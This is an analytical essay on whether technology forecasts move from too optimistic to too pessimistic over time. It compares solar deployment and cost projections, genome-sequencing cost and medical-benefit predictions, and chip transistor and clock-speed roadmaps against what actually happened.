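The defence has some merit, because the IEA publishes several scenarios that assume different policies. Koomey compared three of them. In one, current policies expire on schedule; in the main one, governments renew them; and in the third, governments go considerably further. In the 2017 edition, projected annual installations by 2040 were nearly twice as high if policies were renewed as if they expired, and the stronger policies doubled them again.

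Koomey objects that the scenarios treat policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of installations. Historically, the cost of panels has fallen by 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world starts with 500 GW, roughly its total in 2018, and adds 100 GW a year for 20 years, its total rises to 2,500 GW. That is 2.3 doublings, so panels become 40 to 49% cheaper, yet in the scenario annual installations stay at 100 GW.

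Koomey is also puzzled that the projections had rapid growth stop in the first year. If policy alone had produced the previous decade's growth, keeping the same policies should let that growth continue. He suspects that the model limits how much solar the grid can take, but such limits should take effect gradually as the share of solar rises, and they had not slowed actual growth much.

Market analysts' forecasts provide a separate check because they try to predict what will happen, including what governments will do. According to a 2025 article in pv magazine, first-quarter forecasts by the research firm BloombergNEF have averaged about 10% below actual installations since 2011. Wood Mackenzie, another firm, has a reputation for cautious solar forecasts that it raises a year later. If forecasts made without a fixed-policy rule were also too low, the rule can't fully explain the underestimates.

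BloombergNEF's 10% miss was smaller than the IEA's, but BloombergNEF had a much shorter horizon because it was forecasting a year that had already begun. A forecaster who underestimated each year's growth factor by 10% would be about 41% too low after five years and 65% too low after ten.

Some of the 10% could come from how people count installations. The IEA first put installations in 2025 at 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), and by November 2026 it was using 634 GW. A forecast of 640 GW would have looked 6% too high in April and about right in November, and it is 4% too low by SolarPower Europe's count. Counts differ partly because some use the combined rating of the panels and others use the smaller amount that a plant can feed into the grid. For China in 2025, the country's energy administration counted a little over 315 GW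 on the grid basis, according to the solar news site TaiyangNews, while the IEA counted close to 370 GW.

### The cost forecasts that came after

Cost forecasts offer a cleaner test than deployment forecasts, since governments don't directly decide what a panel costs. The largest recent comparison, *Are we too pessimistic* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025), collects cost assumptions from 40 studies published since 2020. The studies include more than 150 scenarios for large and rooftop solar plants, onshore and offshore wind, and lithium-ion batteries. The assumptions are figures used in energy models or official reports, not answers to surveys that ask experts for probabilities. For large solar plants, the paper compares the assumptions with average prices that the International Renewable Energy Agency collects from actual projects.

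Building a large solar plant cost about $500 per kilowatt on average in 2023, less than almost all the studies had projected for that year. Average projections range from $350 to $1,050 for 2030 and from $160 to $630 for 2050. The researchers conclude that most projections for 2050 are in the same range as today's costs. In the United States, projected costs for 2050 are 30% above current ones. An earlier review of about 20 studies, all published before 2019, also found that most projections put costs too high. The newer forecasts were more accurate but still too high.

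Battery price forecasts were also too high. The price fell from $450 per kilowatt-hour to about $175 by 2020, while even the most optimistic projections for that year were around $250, according to pv magazine's account of the study. Forecasts for 2050 now range from $60 to $360, but some recent project bids are already at or below $60.

Nobody can know yet whether forecasters are too pessimistic about 2050. About half of the solar projections for that year are below the 2023 price, so those forecasters still expect some progress. The claim that the 2050 projections will prove too high assumes that costs will keep falling at roughly the recent rate. The study shows directly that forecasts published between 2020 and 2023 were mostly wrong about 2023.

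The year 2023 was also unusual. The price of polysilicon, the raw material for panels, collapsed as supply chains recovered from the pandemic, and none of the studies foresaw how far solar prices would drop. PV Tech, a trade news site, reports that a price war has since made production unprofitable for many leading Chinese manufacturers. Selling panels at a loss makes progress look faster than it is. Some of the price drop may reverse. US module prices rose by 35% in three months in late 2026, ahead of new import measures, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026).

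A single price cycle can't explain the older errors, though. In 2015 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a US government laboratory, projected that electricity from large solar plants would cost $91 per megawatt-hour in 2050. In 2024 its projection for 2050 was $21, which is 77% lower (both in 2024 dollars). Over the same nine years, its projection for capital cost in 2050 fell from $1,500 to $700 per kilowatt.

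Solar costs have fallen steadily, so a sudden acceleration does not explain the forecast errors. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) finds that the cost of modules and the cost of everything else in a solar plant have each fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Kizhakedath's *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (2026) reports that the total cost of installing large plants fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, which is about 13% a year. Most of the 40 studies projected that costs would fall steeply for a few years and then flatten, with little further decline after 2030. No such slowdown appears in more than 30 years of data. The forecasters may eventually be right, but *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* projects that solar will keep getting cheaper at a steady rate, even as wind approaches a floor.

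### Are solar forecasts now too high?

For about two decades, each new forecast of solar deployment was usually higher than the last. But in its 2025 report on renewables, the IEA lowered its overall forecast by 5%, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV to drive 80% of global renewables growth by 2030*. It cut its forecast for US solar by almost 40%, or around 140 GW by 2030, after the government began to phase out tax credits and restricted projects on federal land. It also lowered its forecast for renewables in China by 5%, or 129 GW, because the government had changed how it buys renewable power.

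Growth in annual solar installations slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe figures reported in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). We can use these figures to test two simple forecasting rules, one that repeats the latest year's installations and another that repeats its percentage growth.

| Forecast made after | Installed that year (GW) | Next year, same installations | Next year, same percentage growth | Installed next year |
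|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 244 | 244 | not calculated | 452 |
| 2023 | 452 | 452 | 836 | 595 |
| 2024 | 595 | 595 | 785 | 664 |
| 2025 | 664 | 664 | 744 | not yet known |

The flat rule, which represents IEA-style forecasting, was 46% too low for 2023, 24% too low for 2024 and 10% too low for 2025. The percentage rule, which extends the boom, was 41% too high for 2024 and 18% too high for 2025. In 2025 pv magazine reported that some analysts expected installations to reach 1,000 GW in 2026, almost exactly the figure that two more years of 32% growth would give.

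Forecasts for 2026 have since come down a long way:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Solar installations in 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Some analysts, as pv magazine reported | 2025 | 1,000 |
| SolarPower Europe | June 2026 | 501 to 724 |
| BloombergNEF | August 2026 | 649 |
| BloombergNEF | October 2026 | 584 |
| IEA | November 2026 | 547 |
| BloombergNEF | 30 November 2026 | 556 |

SolarPower Europe's range comes from GreentechLead's *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025*, and the October figure from *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026). The IEA's forecast and BloombergNEF's other two come from Øvrebø's *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026), a Norwegian article on the slowdown. The IEA forecasts a fall of 14% from 634 GW, which by its count would be the first in more than a decade. But in early December the consultancy Intertek CEA still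 put 2026 near 650 GW, in *Global solar nears 650 GW in 2026* (2026).

If BloombergNEF's latest figure is right, its August forecast was 17% too high with only four months of the year left. Its 2025 forecast, which started at 700 GW and then rose, may also have been too high, since SolarPower Europe eventually reported 664 GW. The two may count differently, but their 2025 totals for China are within 1 GW of each other, so the difference is probably small. BloombergNEF's early forecasts had been too low on average since 2011, but its forecasts now seem to have been too high two years in a row.

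In December 2025, BloombergNEF forecast that solar installations would drop in 2026, with China slowing and the rest of the world growing, but it underestimated how sharply China would slow. Joule Post gives BloombergNEF's estimate for China as 243 GW in 2026, down from 383 GW in 2025, and attributes 73% of the latest cut to China. Chinese developers used to receive fixed payments but now have to sell their power in competitive auctions, at much lower prices.

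BloombergNEF thinks another cause, besides policy, is that several large markets are reaching saturation. When all the panels produce power at noon, the price collapses and grid operators have to switch some plants off. According to Joule Post, this surplus began in Asia and now also affects Brazil and much of Europe. This is the sort of limit that flattens an S-curve, and the surplus gets worse with every added panel unless storage and new demand grow too.

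Forecasters don't think the fall in annual additions is the strict inflection point of an S-curve, though after years of growth it looks like one. On a logistic curve, the final total is twice the total at the midpoint. The world had about 3,000 GW of solar at the beginning of 2026, so a midpoint in 2025 would imply a ceiling of about 6,000 GW. But according to Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, the IEA expects another 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031, which would take the total past that ceiling with no sign of levelling off.

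The new forecasts are nonetheless flat to 2030. The IEA projects 632 GW for 2030, almost the same as its figure for 2025, and BloombergNEF projects 658 GW. In June, SolarPower Europe's middle scenario had 864 GW. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030. Flat forecasts were badly wrong when solar was growing by a third or more each year, but they could be accurate now if saturation and weaker support offset the effect of cheaper panels. The four forecasts differ so much that at least one will be clearly wrong.

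### When the errors changed sign, and how much was policy

Cost forecasts changed first. The forecasts that overestimated how fast the cost of solar electricity would fall were made in the 1970s, and those from the 1980s onwards were about right or too cautious. Forecasts of capital costs changed about a decade later, since those from the 1980s were still too optimistic.

Deployment forecasts from the 1980s were also too high, and the IEA's were mostly too low from the 1993 edition on, so the switch for deployment came around the early 1990s. This date is approximate because McVeigh and colleagues covered the United States, while the IEA's figures are for the world.

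For a time, forecasters were too optimistic about how much solar power people would install, but about right or too pessimistic about what its electricity would cost. Because the technology was equally old in both cases, its age alone can't determine the direction of the error. The price of competing fuels accounted for much of the difference.

New forecasters may not explain the change either. The EIA produced four of the 25 studies that McVeigh and colleagues compared, and the government studies as a group overestimated photovoltaics. The EIA later became known for underestimating renewables. This is weak evidence, because the group result doesn't show what the EIA's own early solar forecasts were.

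Policy explains a good part of the early overestimates. Several of those forecasts assumed generous support that governments later cut, as they did with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's project, and deregulation made competing fuels cheaper. Policy also explains part of the later underestimates, because governments did more for solar than the baseline scenarios assumed. Even cost forecasts depend indirectly on policy, because subsidies raise production, which lowers costs.

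But that indirect effect is too small to account for the cost errors. Costs fall by 20 to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production, so getting from $91 to $21 takes five to seven extra doublings. If the National Renewable Energy Laboratory had been wrong in 2015 only about how many panels the world would make, it would have had to underestimate cumulative production by a factor of 34 to 95. The IEA's flat line, one of the worst deployment forecasts on record, was too low by a factor of six or seven after seven years. Most of the laboratory's revision must therefore reflect a change in its view of the technology itself or of the cost of financing it.

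The downgrades since 2025 are the clearest case of policy affecting forecast errors. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026) reports that GlobalData, an analytics company, attributes the fall to policy shifts in China, the United States and Pakistan. Forecasts that assume current policy will continue are unbiased only if governments are as likely to withdraw support as to add it. For most of the 2000s and 2010s governments mainly added support, which pushed installations above the baseline forecasts. A baseline drawn up in 2024 was too high because the two largest markets changed their rules soon afterwards.

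## Did genomics forecasts change sign?

Forecasts of the cost of reading human DNA were too cautious around 2000, about right in 2004 and too optimistic in 2010. This is the reverse of solar cost forecasts, which started out too optimistic and later became too cautious. Forecasts of the medical benefits of reading DNA have mostly been too optimistic since the late 1990s, with little sign so far of a switch to underestimation.

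A person's genome is their complete DNA, a string of about 3 billion chemical letters, or bases. Sequencing a genome means working out the order of the letters. Many of the best-known forecasts come from Francis Collins, a geneticist who directed the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) from 1993 to 2008 and later ran its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

### The first genome

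The Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence the first human genome, finished two years early and 10% under budget. Estimates made before the budget were much less accurate. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) traces them to a 1985 workshop, where the expected cost was about $100 million over 10 to 20 years. Later workshops in 1985 and 1986 raised the estimated labour from hundreds of person-years to tens of thousands. In 1988 a National Academy of Sciences report proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion in all. The project took 13 years and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

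The earliest cost estimate was far too optimistic and the last one slightly too cautious, which is the order Amara's law predicts. But the two estimates may not cover the same work. The $2.7 billion also paid for new technology, chromosome maps and the sequencing of simpler organisms. The finished human sequence alone cost about $450 million, which is four or five times the 1985 estimate rather than 27 times. The $3 billion was also a budget, and managers have more control over whether a project meets its budget than anyone has over the price of solar panels.

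### Why the cost broke its trend

The project used Sanger sequencing, a method from the 1970s. An enzyme makes many copies of a DNA fragment, and each copy stops at a random point where the enzyme adds a chemically altered base. Sorting the copies by length in a thin tube reveals the order of the bases. By the early 2000s a machine could run hundreds of these reactions at once and read 500 to 600 bases from each.

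The machines that replaced it, called second-generation or massively parallel sequencers, fix millions of DNA fragments to a surface and copy them all at once. Most of the machines detect a flash of light as each base is added. By 2010 a machine could handle more than 100 million fragments in a run, using only a tiny amount of the expensive chemicals for each. The machines read only 75 to 150 bases from each fragment, which makes it hard to assemble a genome from scratch, but by then researchers could line the fragments up against a finished human genome.

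Since 2001, NHGRI has published the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. It counts labour, chemicals, overheads and machines (spread over three years), but not the work of interpreting the results. It estimates the cost per genome by multiplying the cost of a million bases by the genome's length in millions of bases and by the number of times a machine has to read each base to be reliable, which is six for Sanger machines and 30 for most newer ones. The figures below come from Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand (2026), in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, and the yearly rates are calculated from them.

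| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 22% |

Someone who extended the 2001–2007 trend in October 2007 would have forecast a sequencing cost of $1.3 million per genome for October 2011, 168 times the actual cost. On that trend, the cost would not have reached $1,000 until 2028.

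The published curve makes the break look a little more sudden than it was. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand date the faster decline to 2006 or 2007, but the institute left the new machines out of its figures until January 2008. However, the cost of a genome understates the drop in the cost of sequencing, because each base was read more times. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of a million bases fell 104-fold, while the cost of a genome fell only 21-fold.

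### Forecasts of the $1,000 genome

Around the time the first drafts of the human genome appeared, Collins predicted that sequencing a person's genome would cost less than $1,000 by 2030, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine that revisited Collins's predictions in 2021. That forecast isn't among the predictions for 2030 in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project*, slides that Collins showed to science writers in 2010. If GEN is right about the date, the forecast was close to where the old trend was heading, and 11 years too late.

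By 2003 Collins was aiming much higher, calling the technology for a $1,000 genome one of the institute's "most audacious goals for the next decade" (Collins 2003, *Genomics*). A year later, NIH's call for grant applications, *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004), set out a plan for reaching that goal. It put the lowest realistic cost of a genome with Sanger machines at perhaps $5 million. It suggested that new methods that read many fragments at once might be 100 times cheaper than the methods then in use, with early commercial versions possible within five years. A 10,000-fold reduction in cost would need basic research and might take as long as ten years.

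The five-year target was very accurate. When NHGRI (2004) announced the first grants that October, it expected new technology to bring the cost down to about $100,000 within five years. The cost was $108,065 in July 2009 and $70,333 in October 2009. The ten-year target of a 10,000-fold reduction was also about right, if taken literally. The call put the cost at the time at $10 million to $50 million, which made the target $1,000 to $5,000, and the cost in January 2014 was $4,008. But the institute's slogan was $1,000 or less, and the cost in its own data didn't drop below $1,000 until February 2019.

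The people running this programme therefore foresaw the break. They thought the old method was nearly exhausted and were paying 18 teams to develop replacements. Their accuracy is less impressive as forecasting because $38 million in grants helped make the forecast come true. People outside the programme were more surprised. In 2010, Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence?* listed "lightning-fast sequencing" among the decade's unexpected accomplishments.

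By 2010, expectations had caught up with the new rate of progress and then exceeded it. In *Has the revolution arrived?*, Collins (2010) expected the cost of sequencing a genome to fall below $1,000 in three to five years. That August, NHGRI attributed the same forecast to recent news articles in *The Road to the $1000 Genome* (2010), but warned that getting from $10,000 to $1,000 would "not be a trivial endeavor".

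JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence, made the most optimistic dated forecast in December 2010. Its report *The $100 Genome* (2010) started from a retail price of about $20,000 and forecast that it would likely fall below $1,000 by 2012 and to $100 by 2013. The group believed that costs had been falling about 30-fold a year for six years, though elsewhere the report gives a rate of about tenfold a year. Six years at 30-fold would be a 729-million-fold fall, but NHGRI's figures show a fall of about 640-fold. The steepest single year, from October 2007 to October 2008, was a 21-fold drop. The forecasters didn't simply extrapolate the 30-fold rate, which would have taken the price to about $22 by the end of 2012, but their forecast was still far too optimistic.

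JASON had also heard briefings from four experts on sequencing technology, three of them from companies that made or were developing the machines. Pacific Biosciences told the group that by 2014 it would have a machine that could produce 300 billion bases in 15 minutes, enough to read a human genome 100 times. Other companies were promising prices of $100 and even $30, according to Bio-IT World's *The Road to the $1,000 Genome* (2010).

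| Forecast | Made in | NHGRI's figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins: under $1,000 by 2030 | about 2000 | Under $1,000 in February 2019 | Underestimate of progress, by 11 years |
| NIH: 10,000-fold cheaper in about ten years | February 2004 | $4,008 in January 2014 | About right |
| NHGRI: $100,000 within five years | October 2004 | $70,333 in October 2009 | About right |
| Collins: under $1,000 in three to five years | April 2010 | $1,363 in July 2015 | Overestimate, by four to six years |
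| JASON: under $1,000 by 2012 | December 2010 | $6,618 in October 2012 | Overestimate, by about six years |
| JASON: $100 by 2013 | December 2010 | $5,096 in October 2013, $525 in May 2022 | Overestimate, by more than eight years |

How wrong Collins was in 2010 depends on what a $1,000 genome includes. David Dooling of Washington University told Bio-IT World that the phrase covered only the chemicals and the glass slides that hold the DNA, while the widely quoted cost of the Human Genome Project covered everything. The sequencing company Illumina claimed to have reached $1,000 in 2014, within Collins's window. NHGRI's fuller count fell from $4,211 to $1,363 in the spring of 2015, as its centres adopted Illumina's new machines, and then stayed above $1,000 for most of the next four years. Collins was therefore slightly too optimistic by NHGRI's count, but not by Illumina's. JASON's forecast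 of $100 by 2013 was too optimistic under any plausible accounting.

NHGRI stopped updating its figures after 2022, so there is no official cost for 2025 or 2026. *Sequencing Costs*, an online guide for people planning experiments, uses a price of $3 per billion bases, which most of the latest machines could achieve in August 2025. At that price, reading a genome 30 times over would cost about $270, excluding sample preparation. The Chinese company MGI announced a $100 genome in 2020, but that price was for some users of one new machine.

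Cost forecasts therefore went from too pessimistic to too optimistic, the reverse of the order in Amara's law. People who extended the slow trend of the early 2000s expected too small a fall in cost, and people who extended the steep fall of 2007 to 2010 expected too large a one. GEN may also have been too optimistic in 2021, when it wrote that we could "easily anticipate" a $10 genome by 2030. To get there from $270, the cost would have to fall about 46% a year, about twice the average rate since 2011. At the recent rate, it would be about $70 at the end of 2030.

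### What Collins predicted for medicine

In a 1999 lecture, Collins described a young smoker in 2010 who quits after a genetic test shows that his risk of lung cancer is six times higher than normal. In 2000, Collins said that medical treatment might be completely transformed in another 15 or 20 years. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) expected the genetic prediction of disease risks and drug responses to "reach the medical mainstream in the next decade or so", with designer drugs soon after.

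Some forecasts went further than Collins's. Craig Venter, whose company competed with the public project to produce the first draft, said in 2000 that there was at least the potential to end cancer deaths within our lifetimes, according to WORLD's *Humbled science*. The Human Genome Project predicted on its website, now archived by ORNL (Oak Ridge National Laboratory), that by 2020 companies would be selling at least six times as many drugs as the 500 or so on the market in 2000. That would have required about 125 new drugs a year.

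Collins's predictions for 2010 were much more modest than the lecture. There were six of them:

- Genetic tests would predict the risk of a dozen conditions.
- Doctors would be able to reduce the risk for several of these.
- Many primary-care providers would begin to practise genetic medicine.
- Genetic testing of embryos would be widely available, and people would argue fiercely about its limits.
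- The United States would ban genetic discrimination.
- Access to genetic medicine would remain unequal, especially in poorer countries.

In *Nature* in 2010, Collins judged that all six had come true, "with some caveats". The caveats were large, since the effects on clinical medicine had been modest and the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". Collins explained the modest effects with what he called the First Law of Technology, which is another name for Amara's law.

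The predictions were easy to fulfil. Most were that something would be available or would have begun, and none was that patients would be healthier. The last was that a problem would persist. GEN's version of the 2010 list also includes a prediction of successful gene therapy for a few conditions, which Collins did not score in *Nature*. The first two gene therapies that GEN counts as approved in the United States came in 2017, for an inherited form of blindness, and 2019, for spinal muscular atrophy.

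Collins's appeal to the First Law is also odd, because a forecaster whose predictions all came true did not overestimate short-run effects. The law applies better to the people who, as Collins put it, expected dramatic results overnight. The law's other claim, that long-run effects would exceed expectations, was still a forecast in 2010, so it couldn't yet count as evidence.

### The opposite verdict

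Nine years later, the physician Michael Joyner and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth reached the opposite conclusion. In *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, a 2019 viewpoint in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, they checked six predictions from the 1999 lecture about how genetics would improve medicine and argued that all six had largely failed.

The paper's clearest example is the smoker in the lecture. Since 1999 nobody had found a gene that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by six, while smoking multiplies it by 20 to 100. A review of 18 studies found no evidence that telling people their genetic risks changes their behaviour. For common diseases such as diabetes and high blood pressure, researchers had found hundreds of gene variants that together explained only a small part of who falls ill. Trials of genetic tests for setting the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, showed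 no benefit. In a randomised trial, choosing cancer treatments by sequencing tumours worked no better than conventional treatment. The paper concluded that the Human Genome Project had had no effect on life expectancy "or any other public health measure".

The two sides agree on much of the evidence. Collins had already conceded in 2010 that most people's care was unchanged, and Joyner and Paneth acknowledge that sequencing helps diagnose rare diseases and that gene therapy has had impressive results in a few of them. They disagree mainly about whether success means that tests and treatments exist and doctors have begun to use them, as Collins judged it, or that the population is healthier, as Joyner and Paneth did. They also judged different promises, since Collins used the cautious list from 2000 and Joyner and Paneth used the more ambitious lecture.

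Life expectancy is a harsh test, because a cure for a rare disease barely affects it. But Collins's list for 2030 includes an average life span of 90 years, so he did expect genomics to raise life expectancy eventually. Joyner and Paneth have a stake in the argument too, because they want research money to go to problems such as obesity and opioid addiction instead. Even so, the lecture and the promise of a complete transformation by 2015 or 2020 were clearly too optimistic, whichever side defines success better.

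### Predictions for 2020, and since

The predictions for 2020 were bolder than those for 2010, and they did worse. Collins expected gene-based drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure to be reaching the market. Joyner and Paneth found in 2019 that large genetic surveys of common diseases had not filled drug companies' pipelines. Collins also expected doctors to routinely use genetic tests before prescribing many drugs. Mary Relling, a pharmacist at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital who supports such testing, told GEN in 2021 that the practice was still relatively rare.

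Collins's forecasts held up best for cancer, where he predicted treatments that target each tumour's molecular fingerprint. The oncologist Jesse Salk, who also runs a sequencing company, told GEN that this prediction was more accurate than Collins probably realised, since doctors routinely use genetic markers to choose drugs for some lung, breast and bowel cancers. Salk added that it had not fully come true and that doctors were still limited by the number of available treatments.

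Sequencing is now cheap, but genomic medicine is short of complements, as digital music was after Napster. The main obstacle is still interpreting the results. JASON thought that once a genome cost a patient less than $500, doctors could order millions of them, provided that they could make sense of the results. The cost at NHGRI's centres was close to $500 by 2022. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand write in 2026 that researchers now know many thousands of links between genes and health, most of them "still poorly understood or characterized". In 2021 the United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors, and many doctors said they were not comfortable interpreting genetic results.

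Around 2000, Collins underestimated progress in sequencing, forecasting a $1,000 genome in 2030, and overestimated progress in medicine, forecasting a transformation by 2020 at the latest. General optimism or pessimism can't explain both errors. They also don't show that forecasts change sign with the horizon, because the near and distant forecasts were about different things.

After the disappointment, Collins moved the date of the medical revolution back, whereas Amara's law implies that forecasts made then should have been too low. In 2010, according to HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10*, Collins said that most of the revolution lay ahead "in the next 10 to 20 years", or between 2020 and 2030. Collins also expected genetic risk prediction to improve substantially within five years, as better technology found much of the missing inherited risk for common diseases. In 2019, Joyner and Paneth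 still described most of that risk as unexplained. For 2030, Collins forecast that health care based on a patient's genome would be the norm and that many diseases would have gene therapies or gene-based drugs. For that forecast to prove too low, medicine would have to change more in the next four years than it has in the past twenty.

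## Did computing forecasts change sign?

Solar and sequencing costs both fell at a rate forecasters hadn't assumed. Computer chips are a different kind of test because the number of components on a chip has grown fairly steadily for more than sixty years. Most of those components are transistors, tiny electronic switches, and chipmakers fit in more of them mainly by making each one smaller. Forecasters have mostly predicted the number of components well, but they greatly overestimated how fast chips would run and greatly underestimated how many people would buy mobile phones.

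### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore wrote in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that a chip might hold 65,000 components by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. The line implied that the number of components would double every year, a thousandfold increase in ten years.

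Moore's 1965 forecast came true. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he plotted the most complex chips on the market, and their component counts still fitted a doubling every year. But this was a slightly different measure and an easier test, because the 1965 forecast was for the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest to make.

In 1975, Moore based a new forecast on the causes of growth in components per chip since 1959. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32, which together make 640. Since the total was about 65,000, the remaining factor of about 100 had to come from designs that wasted less space. Moore saw no reason for the first two trends to slow down soon. But the newest memory chip had almost no wasted space left, so he thought better designs could add at most another factor of four. He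 therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980, with several million components on a chip by 1985.

Million-bit memory chips went on sale in the mid-1980s. With a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, they had a little over two million components, slightly fewer than Moore expected. Another decade of annual doubling would have meant 67 million. Moore anticipated the slowdown because he understood what had driven the earlier growth.

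Doubling has since slowed from the two-year rate, which would have taken 65,000 components in 1975 to about 3 trillion in 2026. *This is the next jump in technology* (Greene, 2026) reports that IBM researchers have made a chip with 100 billion transistors, which implies a doubling every two and a half years. The real slowdown is probably smaller, because Moore's 1975 chip was a memory chip, and memory chips pack components more tightly than processors do. Mollick (2006) quotes a description of Moore's law as "the only stable ruler" for companies and considers such praise unwarranted given the law's actual record.

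### Predictions that miniaturisation would end

In 1992 the US chip industry began publishing a shared roadmap that looked 15 years ahead. It later became international, and 839 experts contributed to the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001). These roadmaps contain some of the best-documented predictions that chips would soon stop shrinking, or shrink more slowly.

| Prediction | Made by | Outcome |
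|---|---|---|
| Design improvements are nearly used up, so growth will slow | Moore, 1975 | Correct |
| Features will shrink by 30% every three years | US roadmap, 1994 | They shrank that much every two years |
| A lack of solutions could block further shrinking by 2005 | ITRS, 1999 | Shrinking continued |
| The block could come as early as 2003 | ITRS, 2001 | Shrinking continued |
| Flat transistors may start to give way to new shapes by about 2007 | ITRS, 2001 | Intel first sold the new shapes in 2012 |

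The predictions of the 1990s were mostly too cautious. According to *Looking to the Future*, an article on the last ITRS report, the first US roadmap predicted chips with features of 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) for 2007. By 2001 the industry expected them in 2003. Andrew Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, showed the error in the 1994 forecast on a slide in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002). Another slide showed the latest forecast, a return to the slower pace of one chip generation every three years, with the note "but….so we have said before".

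The warnings of 1999 and 2001 concerned what the contributors called the "Red Brick Wall". They coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to manufacture it, and the red areas were getting closer to the present. A main worry was the insulating layer inside each transistor, which was now less than 2 nanometres thick and leaked current. Engineers had worked on replacement materials since the mid-1990s, and Intel began selling chips with one in 2007. Kahng's slides had put the change for fast processors at "2007 or beyond". The wall never arrived, although the experts had correctly identified this obstacle and predicted well when the remedy would come.

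Researchers could also use a red mark to decide where to work, which could help prevent the failure it indicated. The news site Design & Reuse reported in 2001 that the industry had solved a few of the red problems from 1999, while others had moved back by a year or more. Robert Dennard, an IBM engineer who worked out the theory of shrinking transistors, later said that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

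### Why clock speeds stopped

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs each second, measured in gigahertz (GHz), or billions of steps per second. The 2001 roadmap forecast both clock speeds and transistor counts, so the two forecasts can be compared.

| Year | Transistors on a fast processor, forecast | Clock speed, forecast | Chips that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.2 billion | 11.5 GHz | IBM's POWER7 ran at up to 4.25 GHz |
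| 2013 | 4.4 billion | 19.3 GHz | Intel's Ivy Bridge server family had up to 4.3 billion transistors and ran at up to 3.7 GHz |
| 2016 | 8.8 billion | 28.8 GHz | The largest chips had about 15 billion transistors; IBM's POWER8, from 2014, ran at up to 5 GHz |

The forecast of transistor count for 2013 was almost exactly right, but the forecast of clock speed was five times too high. The transistor forecast was partly lucky, because Intel's largest Ivy Bridge chip covered about 540 square millimetres and the roadmap had assumed 310. Its transistors were only a little more than half as dense as forecast.

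The clock forecasts also test the horizon version of Amara's law, because they were all made at once. The roadmap forecast 3.1 GHz for 2003, and Intel's fastest processor that year ran at 3.2 GHz. The forecasts for later years were too high, by a factor of nearly three for 2010 and more than five for 2013, whereas under Amara's law they should have become too low.

Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. HEPiX's *Processor Trends* (2024), slides from a group that follows computing hardware for physics laboratories, describes Dennard scaling, the rule that had held until then. If engineers shrink a transistor's length and width by a factor of 1.4, it takes up half the area and can switch 1.4 times as fast. If they also lower its voltage by the same factor, it uses half the power. They can then fit twice as many transistors in the same space and run them faster without producing more heat.

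The rule depends on lowering the voltage. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it moves per volt), the square of the voltage and the clock speed. Shrinking a transistor by a factor of 1.4 divides its capacitance by 1.4 and lets the clock speed rise by the same factor, so at the same voltage it uses as much power as before. A chip with twice as many transistors then gives off twice the heat, or about 40% more if engineers keep the clock speed the same.

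Operating voltage could not keep falling because transistors leak current even when they are off. To lower a transistor's operating voltage without slowing it down, designers must also lower the voltage at which it switches on, and the leakage then grows exponentially. According to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, operating voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005, when leakage and heat stopped the old pattern.

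Transistors could still get smaller without running faster. Designers used the extra transistors that fit on a chip for memory and for multiple processors, or cores. Kahng had already noted in his slides that using more cores at a lower speed and voltage saves power overall.

### Did the experts see the limit coming?

Dennard and his colleagues described the leakage problem in 1974, in the same paper that gave the scaling rule. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online investigation of the record, also found a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi that explained the problem in detail. They expected leakage to remain manageable until 2004, which was close to the actual date.

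The 2001 roadmap's contributors knew about leakage too, and they had already lowered their expectations. Clock speed had been doubling with each generation of chips, with a factor of 1.4 coming from smaller transistors and another 1.4 from splitting the work into shorter steps. According to Kahng's slides, the second source was running out, so the contributors forecast a slower rise. But they still assumed that smaller transistors would keep getting faster at the old rate. The device table in the slides shows that, by 2016, this would require a fast transistor to switch on at 0.003 volts, down from 0.19 in 2001, and to leak a thousand times as much current when off, so it would barely switch off.

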